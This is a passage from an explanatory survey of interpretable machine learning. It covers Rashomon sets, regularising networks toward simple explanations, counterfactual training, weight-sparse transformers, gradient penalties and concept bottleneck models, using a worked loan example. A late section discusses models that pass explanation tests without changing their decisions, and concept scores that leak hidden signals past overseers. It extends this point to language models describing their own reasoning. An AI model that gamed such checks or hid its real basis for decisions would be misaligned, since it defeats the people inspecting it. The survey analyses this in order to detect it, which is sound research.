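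The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a Rashomon set contains a simple model. The set could be large because it contains many variants of one complicated model. Its size also depends on the standard of comparison, for which Rudin suggests the accuracy of boosted trees. On the loan-default data, switching the standard from CatBoost to TabPFN-3 would raise the threshold by 0.014 and exclude some models that had qualified.

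Finding a simple model can also be hard when one exists. CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data, but one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Her weaker proposal allows for this, because firms would have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods and so would at least have to try some. But a firm that wanted to keep its black box would have little reason to try hard.

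### What people do with a clear model

Even if all four premises hold, replacing a black box may not improve decisions if people misuse the model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) report experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* in which about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see how it worked or only what it predicted. The models were otherwise functionally identical, so differences in accuracy could not explain differences in how people used them.

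People who saw a clear model with two features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see how it worked were less able to detect and correct the mistake. The researchers suspect that information overload was the cause.

These results apply more to everyday use of a model than to its inspection before it goes into service. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma term by studying their model at length, while the participants estimated one apartment price after another. A loan officer with a queue of applications is in much the same position as the participants. A lender that adopts a readable model should therefore not rely on its loan officers to catch the model's mistakes, and may need a separate check for unusual applications.

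## Steering training toward models that are simpler to explain

A lender that wants to keep a neural network can change the training objective to favour one that is easier to explain. This need not make predictions much worse if, as the argument from Rashomon sets also assumes, many different networks predict about equally well from the same data. Some methods use reasons that people supply, while others need only the data and a measure of how hard a model is to explain.

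### A penalty on the loan model

The loan formula is awkward to explain because the term 0.4AB makes the value of low debt depend on income. Suppose the lender replaces 0.4 with an adjustable coefficient w and adds the penalty λw² to the mean squared error. For any w, training refits the constant and the coefficients of A, B and C to minimize the error.

After refitting, every score is off by (0.4 − w)/4. It is too high for people who have a steady income or low debt but not both, and too low for everyone else. Training therefore minimises

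0.185 + (0.4 − w)²/16 + λw²

where 0.185 is the error of the original model. The minimum is at w = 0.4/(1 + 16λ). The refused applicant has a steady income but high debt, so their score is 0.5 + (0.4 − w)/4, or 0.6 − w/4.

| λ | w | Value of low debt with a steady income | Value of low debt without one | Added error | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.500, refused |
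| 1/48 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.525, refused |
| 3/16 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0056 | 0.575, approved |

The refusal becomes an approval at λ = 1/16, and no value of λ changes any of the other seven decisions.

The penalty makes the model easier to describe. The best additive surrogate is 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.1C for every λ, and its mean squared distance from the model is w²/16, which shrinks as λ grows. At λ = 3/16 the surrogate matches all eight of the model's decisions, up from seven. But the surrogate gives the refused applicant 0.6 at every λ, so its fidelity rose only because the model now approves that applicant too.

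### Training a network to resemble a short tree

The tree penalty from *Beyond Sparsity*, which counts the questions in a decision tree that imitates the network, is difficult to use in training. Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how a slight change in each parameter would affect the objective, then adjusting the parameters to lower it. But a slight change in a parameter usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally alters it abruptly, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters.

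The researchers' solution was to train a second, small network that estimates the count from the main network's parameters. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Fit a decision tree to the main network's yes-or-no answers, with at least five records at each end point, prune it using separate records, and work out the average number of questions per record.
2. Store this average together with the main network's current parameters. Because one training run yields few such pairs, add more from random parameters and from fresh runs.
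3. Train the small network on about 100 pairs, dropping old ones as the main network's parameters move away from them.
4. Train the main network on its error plus λ times the estimate, which does change smoothly with the parameters. Repeat the earlier steps from time to time.

Training takes only slightly longer if the small network is retrained rarely. On a speech task where it was retrained once every 25 passes through the data, a pass took 2,191 seconds on average, compared with 2,116 with an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters.

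The main medical test, from 2017, used small recurrent networks that read the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis hour by hour. Where the trees averaged 2 to 10 questions, networks trained directly for short trees had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with ordinary penalties and equally short trees. This shows that training directly for short trees works better than relying on small parameters to produce them. It does not show how such a network would compare with today's tabular models.

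These comparisons measure AUC on the network but path length on the tree. Across twelve prediction tasks, the tree agreed with the network on 81% to 93% of test examples. On the rest, a doctor following the tree would reach the opposite of the network's answer. The hospital could find those cases by running both models, but it would have no explanation for them. It could instead use the tree's predictions, which would remove the disagreement but might reduce accuracy.

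The disagreement between the tree and the network also makes it harder to learn from the tree. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its questions all concerned breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. This led to hypotheses about influences missing from the data. But the tree and the network agreed least on this outcome, 81% of the time in a test on a network half the size, so the strange pattern may come from the tree and not from the network.

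For some problems, no short tree closely approximates an accurate network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* adds a regional version for these cases. Experts divide the inputs into groups, and the penalty applies to a separate tree for each group. For example, doctors already use different rules for surgical and other intensive-care patients. If the lender divided its applicants by income, one group would need a single question about debt and the other none. Part of the complexity then moves into the division, which is acceptable if people already think in those groups.

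### Training a network to fit its local explanations

A lender that plans to give each applicant a short linear formula can penalise the network wherever such formulas fit badly. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call their version ExpO, for explanation-based optimisation. For each training record x, the program creates m slightly altered copies x′ and runs the network on them. It then finds the linear formula g that best matches the network's outputs on these copies. The penalty is the error that remains:

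R(f, x) = (1/m) Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))²

Training minimises the ordinary error plus γ times the average of R, where γ has the same role as λ. A standard calculation gives the best linear formula directly and can be differentiated for gradient descent, so ExpO needs no second network to estimate the penalty.

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. If each loan applicant's neighbourhood contains all eight combinations, R is w²/16, and ExpO with γ = 16λ is exactly the penalty λw² from the loan example. If the neighbourhood contains only the applicant and the three records that differ in one feature, a linear formula fits any four such scores perfectly, so R is zero and the penalty changes nothing. Plumb and colleagues trained with fairly large alterations, typically half a standard deviation in each feature, and tested the explanations on alterations a fifth of that size.

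On seven datasets with numerical outcomes, ExpO usually cut the error of the local explanations by more than half, and by about a quarter at worst. Prediction error stayed about the same or fell. The improvement appeared on records held back from training. It also appeared with MAPLE, an explanation method that chooses its neighbourhoods differently from ExpO, so the networks had not merely adapted to one way of measuring explanation error.

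Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants changed one feature at a time to raise a model's predicted house price to a target, and saw a new explanation after every change. The 54 people whose results counted needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the ordinary model liked that they could reach the target quickly with it, probably because its unreliable explanations sometimes led to a lucky jump toward the target.

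This task is close to what a refused applicant wants to do, but much easier. Participants could correct a bad step immediately, while an applicant may spend a year paying off debt before finding out whether the advice was right. The experiment also treated every change as equally practical and hid the names of the features so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses.

A model that suits one kind of explanation may not suit another. Plumb and colleagues observe that LIME explains small decision trees poorly, because a tree's output changes abruptly at each question and a linear formula can't match those changes. The tree penalty would therefore tend to produce the kind of network ExpO is meant to avoid. A lender has to choose the form of its explanations before it trains the model.

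*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) adds two penalties on attributions to the training of boosted trees. The first grows when many features share the credit for a prediction, and the second grows when attributions differ between records. On five classification datasets, the share of credit going to the top features rose from 0.855 to 0.891 and AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.964. But measured stability, which the second penalty was meant to improve, fell slightly from 0.865 to 0.860. The second penalty also compares every pair of records, including very different ones, so a strong version would favour a model with the same attributions for every record.

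### Training with counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation can be true of the model and still be useless to an applicant, for instance if it describes somebody unlike any real borrower or requires them to become younger. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the model so that such explanations become rarer. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a sample of training records and pick, for each one, an outcome that the model does not currently predict.
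2. Change the record's features little by little in the direction that raises the model's score for that outcome, until the model predicts it. The result is a counterfactual, x′.
3. Pick a real record x⁺ that has the outcome, and add the penalty s(x′) − s(x⁺), where s is the model's raw score for the outcome. Reducing this penalty lowers the score of the invented case and raises that of the real one.
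4. Go back to an early point in the search, where the features had barely moved, and train the model to keep its original answer there.
5. Update the model on its ordinary error plus these penalties.

As training continues, a search has to get closer to real records before the model changes its answer. The lender can also declare some features fixed, such as age. The search then leaves age unchanged, and the comparison in step 3 ignores differences in age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under fairly strict assumptions about the data, this makes a linear model rely relatively less on the fixed feature.

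They tested the method on nine datasets, two of which concern credit. Each entry gives the effect compared with an ordinary network:

| | Credit card defaults | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between counterfactuals and real records | 10% lower | 11% lower |
| Size of the change needed, with age fixed | 18% higher | 66% lower |
| Model's sensitivity to age | from 0.20 to 0.00 | from 0.16 to 0.71 |
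| Searches that found a counterfactual, with age fixed | from 100% to 74% | from 100% to 97% |

The counterfactuals became somewhat more realistic on both datasets, but both results are mixed. On the credit card data, the model stopped using age, but the counterfactuals required larger changes and about a quarter of the searches failed. The averages in the first two rows cover only successful searches, so they leave out the people for whom counterfactuals were hardest to find. On the other dataset, the required changes shrank, but the model became more sensitive to age and noticeably less accurate.

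Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches succeed more often, and that a counterfactual may be easy to find but impossible to carry out. They also warn that a lender could misuse the method by basing loans on things that disadvantaged applicants find hardest to change. If the lender protects age, the model may still use other features as proxies for it. Even an applicant who follows a realistic counterfactual may be no more likely to repay, like the applicant whose uncle cleared the debt.

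### Language models with few connections

A language model has no short list of meaningful inputs from which to build a decision tree or a linear formula, so researchers have instead tried to simplify its internal connections. The parameters that connect one part of a network to another are called weights, and in an ordinary, or dense, model nearly all of them are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code so that nearly all of the weights were exactly zero.

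In one method, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero after every step. This puts a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of penalizing them. Training starts with all the weights in use and reduces their number over roughly the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. The resulting model still has to be explained.

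To explain it, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, in each of which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the job alone:

1. Treat every neuron, every attention channel and every point where a layer reads or writes the running list as a node, and every nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge.
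2. Learn which nodes to keep by minimising the error on the task plus a charge for each node.
3. Hold every deleted node at its average activity over ordinary code.
4. Stop at the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When they deleted a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the circuit's task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

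One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a quoted string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 edges in all, so most of their edges serve other purposes.

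The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit is that they used it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average gets weaker as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The complete model did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

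Some circuits are less tidy. Gao and colleagues studied three closely and expected that two of them would be hard to trace without already knowing the task. Each of the three took a researcher about a day of work.

### What sparsity costs

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and predictions. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues reported that this was still difficult in November 2026.

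Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues doubt that these models will ever match the most capable ones. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the developers says that having to train a new model is a downside they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

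Researchers have tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connect the two with bridges, which translate each model's activity into the other's before each layer. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's prediction in mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

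A researcher can then alter one understandable node in the sparse model, translate the change across a bridge and see how the dense model responds. When Gao and colleagues altered the node for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. This is early evidence from only two tasks in a four-layer model. A bridged model also imitates the dense one, as a transcoder does, so it could reach the same outputs by different steps.

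### Whether the circuits are real

A small circuit that performs a task may not reflect how the full model performs it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori then searched for a circuit for an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

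Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They apparently gave the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, a shortcut that worked on the sentences used in the search.

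Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training. The two studies also treated deleted nodes differently. Drori set them to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits, but concedes that holding them at their averages, as the OpenAI team did, may be more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The support for the OpenAI team's bracket circuit goes beyond its size, because it correctly predicted how the complete model would fail. A circuit without such a test might be an artifact of the search.

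In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the search by studying one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model. They set a weight to zero, find the places in ordinary text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. In the OpenAI model, for example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

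A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that covered everything would pass without describing anything. The researchers then repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Weights that passed on one fresh sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
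|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a public dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training helps, and the gap is wider under the stricter test, but even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules can't express, because the rules use only nearby words. When the method does succeed, the rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

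Another method limits how many neurons are active at once, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at any token. They had a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons, compared with 61% for those of a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one.

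Because this model's working units are known, it can also be used to test imitations. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on one of its layers with the correct number of features. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with 1% error, but the closest match to a real neuron's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.71 on average.

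## Steering training with reasons and concepts that people supply

A complexity penalty does not reflect which features should matter, so it can lead to a simple model that relies on the wrong feature. People who know the subject can help by marking features that should not affect a decision, or by naming the concepts that the model should use.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Return to the lender in whose records low debt and a long credit history always go together. Two formulas fit those records equally well:

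0.2 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

0.2 + 0.2A + 0.1C + 0.4AC

One formula relies on debt and the other on credit history. For the refused applicant, whose combination of debt and credit history is missing from the records, the debt formula gives 0.4 and the history formula gives 0.9. If a loan officer marks credit history as irrelevant, a penalty on any effect it has will tip the choice toward the debt formula. If the officer wrongly marks debt as irrelevant instead, the same procedure will choose the history formula.

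Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, apply this idea to neural networks through input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. Training minimises

−Σ log(probability of the right answer) + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first sum is the ordinary error. In the second, xₙd is feature d of record n, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to answer k. Aₙd is 1 if a person has marked that feature as irrelevant for that record and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add nothing to this sum. The last sum is the usual penalty on the size of the parameters, θ.

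The researchers chose not to reward large gradients on relevant features, because even a relevant feature should have little effect on a clear-cut case, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since people's markings may be imprecise.

Ross and colleagues' main test used images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network classified 96% of new images correctly. They then added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, because it had learned to rely on the square's shade. Ross and colleagues report that penalising gradients on the square overcomes the problem.

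In another test, a network learned to sort tiny coloured images into two classes. Either of two rules separated the classes perfectly, one based on the four corners and the other on the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the top-row rule instead, and 50 marked images, 0.2% of the data, were enough if every training step included some of them.

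The method can also search for alternatives when nobody knows which features are irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains another network that has to avoid them, and repeats. On the coloured images, this produced networks that learned each of the two rules, then one that did no better than guessing. An expert can pick the model with the most sensible reasons from such a series, much as Rudin suggests choosing from a Rashomon set.

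### Removing a wrong reason does not supply the right one

In the pneumonia data, a doctor could mark asthma as irrelevant. The penalty would push its effect toward zero, but asthma should raise the predicted risk, and nothing in the objective would make it do so. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, make this criticism in general terms and add that the error and the penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions, which slows training or leaves it at a poor solution. They argue that it is simpler to remove a known misleading cue from the data.

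Their own method uses marks showing which features of an image should matter. It alternates between ordinary training and adjusting an extra layer so that the network's internal features for the whole image resemble its features for the marked region alone.

To see which rule a network had learned, they tested it on new shapes that follow the same rule. Networks trained to tell drawings of foxes (triangular heads) from cats (round heads) had to tell bare triangles from circles. Networks trained on whether a triangle points up had to judge pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Each figure is the average accuracy of 30 networks trained on equal numbers from each class:

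| Training images | New shapes | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 100 triangles | Pentagons | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

The gradient penalty did slightly worse than no penalty in all three rows. This doesn't contradict the digit experiment, which had plenty of data and one known cue to suppress. Here the networks had few images and no single shortcut to avoid, so they needed to learn the right rule.

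At the rates Tao and Shokri quote, marking a region costs about 3.6 cents an image and a label costs 1.2 cents, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. Their method needed between a third and a tenth as many images to reach a given accuracy, and it saves money when that fraction is below a quarter.

### Matching the words that people highlight

For text, people can highlight the words that justify a label, which researchers call a rationale. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on about 19,000 English posts and 6,400 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each harmful post, they added a penalty that grows as the classifier's word scores depart from the words people highlighted:

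λ Σ r(i) log(r(i)/e(i))

Here r(i) is word i's share of the highlighting and e(i) is its share of the explanation. They tried four ways of computing e: LIME, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and the network's attention weights.

The table gives English results before the slash and Hinglish results after it. F1 combines the share of harmful posts that the classifier caught with the share of flagged posts that were harmful. Agreement is F1 applied to the highlighted words. The last column shows how much the classifier's confidence fell when the researchers deleted the words its explanation picked out, which is a common test of faithfulness.

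| Explanation used in training | F1 | Agreement with people | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 / 0.83 | not given | not given |
| LIME | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.26 / 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.30 |

F1 rose by 0.02 at most. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and faithfulness also improved, but they give no figures for the classifier trained without rationales, so readers cannot check this. Methods that did well on one of the three measures did not always do well on the others. In Hinglish, training on attention tied for the best F1 but scored worst on faithfulness, while LIME agreed best with people and integrated gradients were the most faithful.

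We have no reason to expect the three to rise together. People highlight words that would convince another person, but a classifier may do just as well using different words. If it relies on those, an explanation that matches the highlighting is less faithful than one that shows the words the classifier used.

### Deciding through named concepts

People can also build their knowledge into the structure of a network. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network for biology in which each neuron stands for a gene or a known group of genes, and the connections follow known influences between them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method that works wherever people can label the training examples with concepts.

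A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns the input x into a score for each concept, and the second, f, turns those scores into a decision:

x → g(x) = ĉ → f(ĉ) = ŷ

The second part receives only the concept scores. An engineer converts an ordinary network to this design by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for getting the concepts wrong.

Suppose the lender receives bank statements instead of the three features. The first part of the model would estimate from a statement whether the applicant has a steady income, low debt and a long credit history, and the loan formula would calculate the score from those estimates. If the network mistook transfers between the refused applicant's own accounts for loan repayments, a loan officer could change the "low debt" concept from 0 to 1. The score would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the applicant would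 get the loan.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts:

1. Independent training fits f to the true concepts and g to the inputs, separately. The two meet only when the model is in use.
2. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions, so that f can allow for g's mistakes.
3. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error on the decision plus λ times the error on the concepts. The concepts can then shift in whatever way helps the decision.

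They tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, to predict the severity of a patient's arthritis on a four-level scale. For the birds, it chose among 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | X-ray error, in grades | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
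|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

An ordinary network has no concept scores, so the last figure comes from a simple model trained to predict the attributes from the network's internal activity. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase errors. Radiologists assign the arthritis grade by looking at these same concepts, so little useful information lies outside them. The bird attributes leave out more of what distinguishes the species, and even the jointly trained bottleneck model made more errors than the ordinary network.

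When the researchers simulated an expert who corrects some of the concept scores, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. A correction changes the model's information about the patient, so it can help even if the concept doesn't cause the disease. Swelling, for example, may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it.

### When a concept score carries more than its name

The bank statements may also show gambling, which the lender did not list as a concept. A jointly trained network could give people with a steady income a score of 0.9 on the income concept if they don't gamble and 0.7 if they do. Both scores count as "yes", so the income prediction is correct either way, but the second part of the network can use the difference to mark gamblers down. This is called leakage. An officer who checks a gambler's income and raises the score to 1 would erase the gambling signal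 without knowing it was there.

The bird results may contain an example. The jointly trained model's error rate in identifying species was 4.4 percentage points lower than the sequentially trained model's, although it predicted attributes only slightly better. Its attribute scores may have carried extra information about the species, though small improvements in 112 attributes could also have added up to the difference. The scores could carry such information because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore learn to predict black wings by recognising a crow's beak.

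Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, come closer to measuring the effect. Their language models predict words partly through named concepts. Training sometimes replaces a model's concept scores with the true labels, which prevents later steps from relying on anything hidden in the scores. For one small model, training kept making this replacement half the time, and for another it gradually stopped. The two models were about equally good at language tasks. A separate language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words each concept promoted matched its name. The average was about 3.7 for the first model and 2.6 for the second. The ratings don't show what extra information the scores carried, but they do show that a concept's function can move away from its name without the usual tests detecting it.

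Independent training is the strictest remedy because the second part learns only from true yes-or-no labels, so it can't learn a code hidden in the scores. But it also can't adapt to the first part's mistakes, which may be why independent training did worse on the X-rays.

Another remedy is to give the extra information a separate channel. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid models in which an unlabelled side channel runs alongside the concepts. The model is then less likely to encode extra information in the concept scores, but it may send most of its reasoning through the side channel. One language model, CB-LLM, therefore uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from the side channel. This stops the side channel from duplicating the concepts, but the concept scores can still carry other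 information.

### Concepts at the scale of a language model

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, used this hybrid design in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They needed concept labels for more text than people could read, so a language model tagged 44 million short passages, and a program grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model trained on the result then labelled about 11 billion passages.

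Steerling-8B has 32 layers of the usual opaque kind. The constraint comes after them, where the model splits its final list of numbers, h, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The second, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is the part of h that the other two don't capture. The step from h to the score of each possible next word is linear, so every score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at a time.

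Because the remainder makes up any difference, the three parts always add up to h, and no information has to pass through the concepts. Randomly switching the remainder off during training discourages the model from relying on it. When the researchers removed it entirely from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept it. They also say that the design does not make the whole model understandable. A user can see that a concept raised a word's score, but not how the 32 layers determined that the concept was present.

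After training on 1.35 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider among models trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%. We can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in their data and design.

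The researchers trained smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays the same at every scale. However, the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B. It therefore reduces the performance of the smallest models most, which makes models with concepts seem to improve faster with size. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

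They checked the explanations in several ways:

- **Share of the prediction.** Concepts account for 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score, rising to 89% after instruction training. This includes the unlabelled concepts, and the researchers don't report the named ones separately.
- **Match between name and effect.** The words that a concept promotes most scored 3.77 out of 5 for how well they fit its name, as judged by a language model.
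- **Recognisable names.** People who saw only the words typical of a concept's passages found a recognisable idea 55% of the time and an incoherent one 17% of the time. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names above names written by other people, 3.98 to 3.50.
- **Steering.** Adding a concept's direction inside the model should make it write about that concept. Before any special training, this brought out the concept slightly better than asking for it in the prompt, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never responded at any strength.

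The study with people tested the concepts' names only against the labelled text. The evidence on whether the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests comes from the language model's ratings and the steering experiments.

### Passing the test without changing the decision

Training improves whatever the engineer measures, but a model may score well on that measure while still making decisions much as it did before. This objection applies to every method in this section and to language models trained to describe their own reasoning.

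The gradient penalty can miss a network's reliance on credit history, C. Suppose the network's loan score is flat when C is near 0 or 1 but jumps by 0.1 in between. Every applicant has a C of exactly 0 or 1, so the gradient and the penalty are zero for all of them, even though credit history shifts every score by 0.1. For a yes-or-no decision, the penalty also vanishes at a score of exactly 0.5, the refused applicant's score, because the logarithms of the two probabilities then change by equal and opposite amounts.

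Leakage is better evidence for the objection because it can arise in ordinary training without anyone contriving it. In the gambling example, the income concept passes its accuracy test perfectly, but the decision depends on something else. Koh and colleagues concede that their own checks have a related problem, since a model can use a misleading cue to predict concepts accurately if the test data contain the same cue.

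One reply is to intervene on the model by changing a concept score and seeing how the decision changes. In a strict bottleneck, the decision depends only on the concept scores, so this test shows what the score does. But it doesn't show that the score's name is accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing the score, and only the label is wrong. To find leakage, a tester has to change the hidden fact and leave the named one alone, for instance by deleting the gambling payments from a statement and checking whether the income score changes.

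Interventions also provide weaker evidence that a model relies on a concept in ordinary use once the model has been trained to respond to them. After the disappointing steering results, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to activate whichever concept they injected and to produce words associated with it. This made the model easier to control, and its score for how clearly the concept came through rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale of 0 to 2.

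Tests on new cases avoid this difficulty because they check the model's decisions rather than its explanations. A digit network that still relied on the grey square would fail when the shades became random, however clean its gradients looked. The bare triangles and circles that Tao and Shokri used are the same kind of test. Such tests catch only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for, and they need cases in which the right and wrong reasons lead to different answers. Because low debt and a long credit history always go together in the lender's records, the lender would have to look for people with one but not the other. The refused applicant is one of them, and a score near 0.9 would show that the model had learned to rely on credit history.

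## Methods that explain one prediction

A lender can also leave its model and its training alone and explain only the refusal. The applicant scored 0.5 and needed 0.55. Most methods for explaining a single prediction run the model on altered versions of the input and report how the output changes. Three yes-or-no features allow only seven altered versions:

| Change to the applicant's record | Score | Decision |
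|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | refuse |
| No steady income | 0.3 | refuse |
| Low debt | 0.9 | approve |
| Short credit history | 0.4 | refuse |
| No steady income, low debt | 0.3 | refuse |
| No steady income, short history | 0.2 | refuse |
| Low debt, short history | 0.8 | approve |
| All three | 0.2 | refuse |

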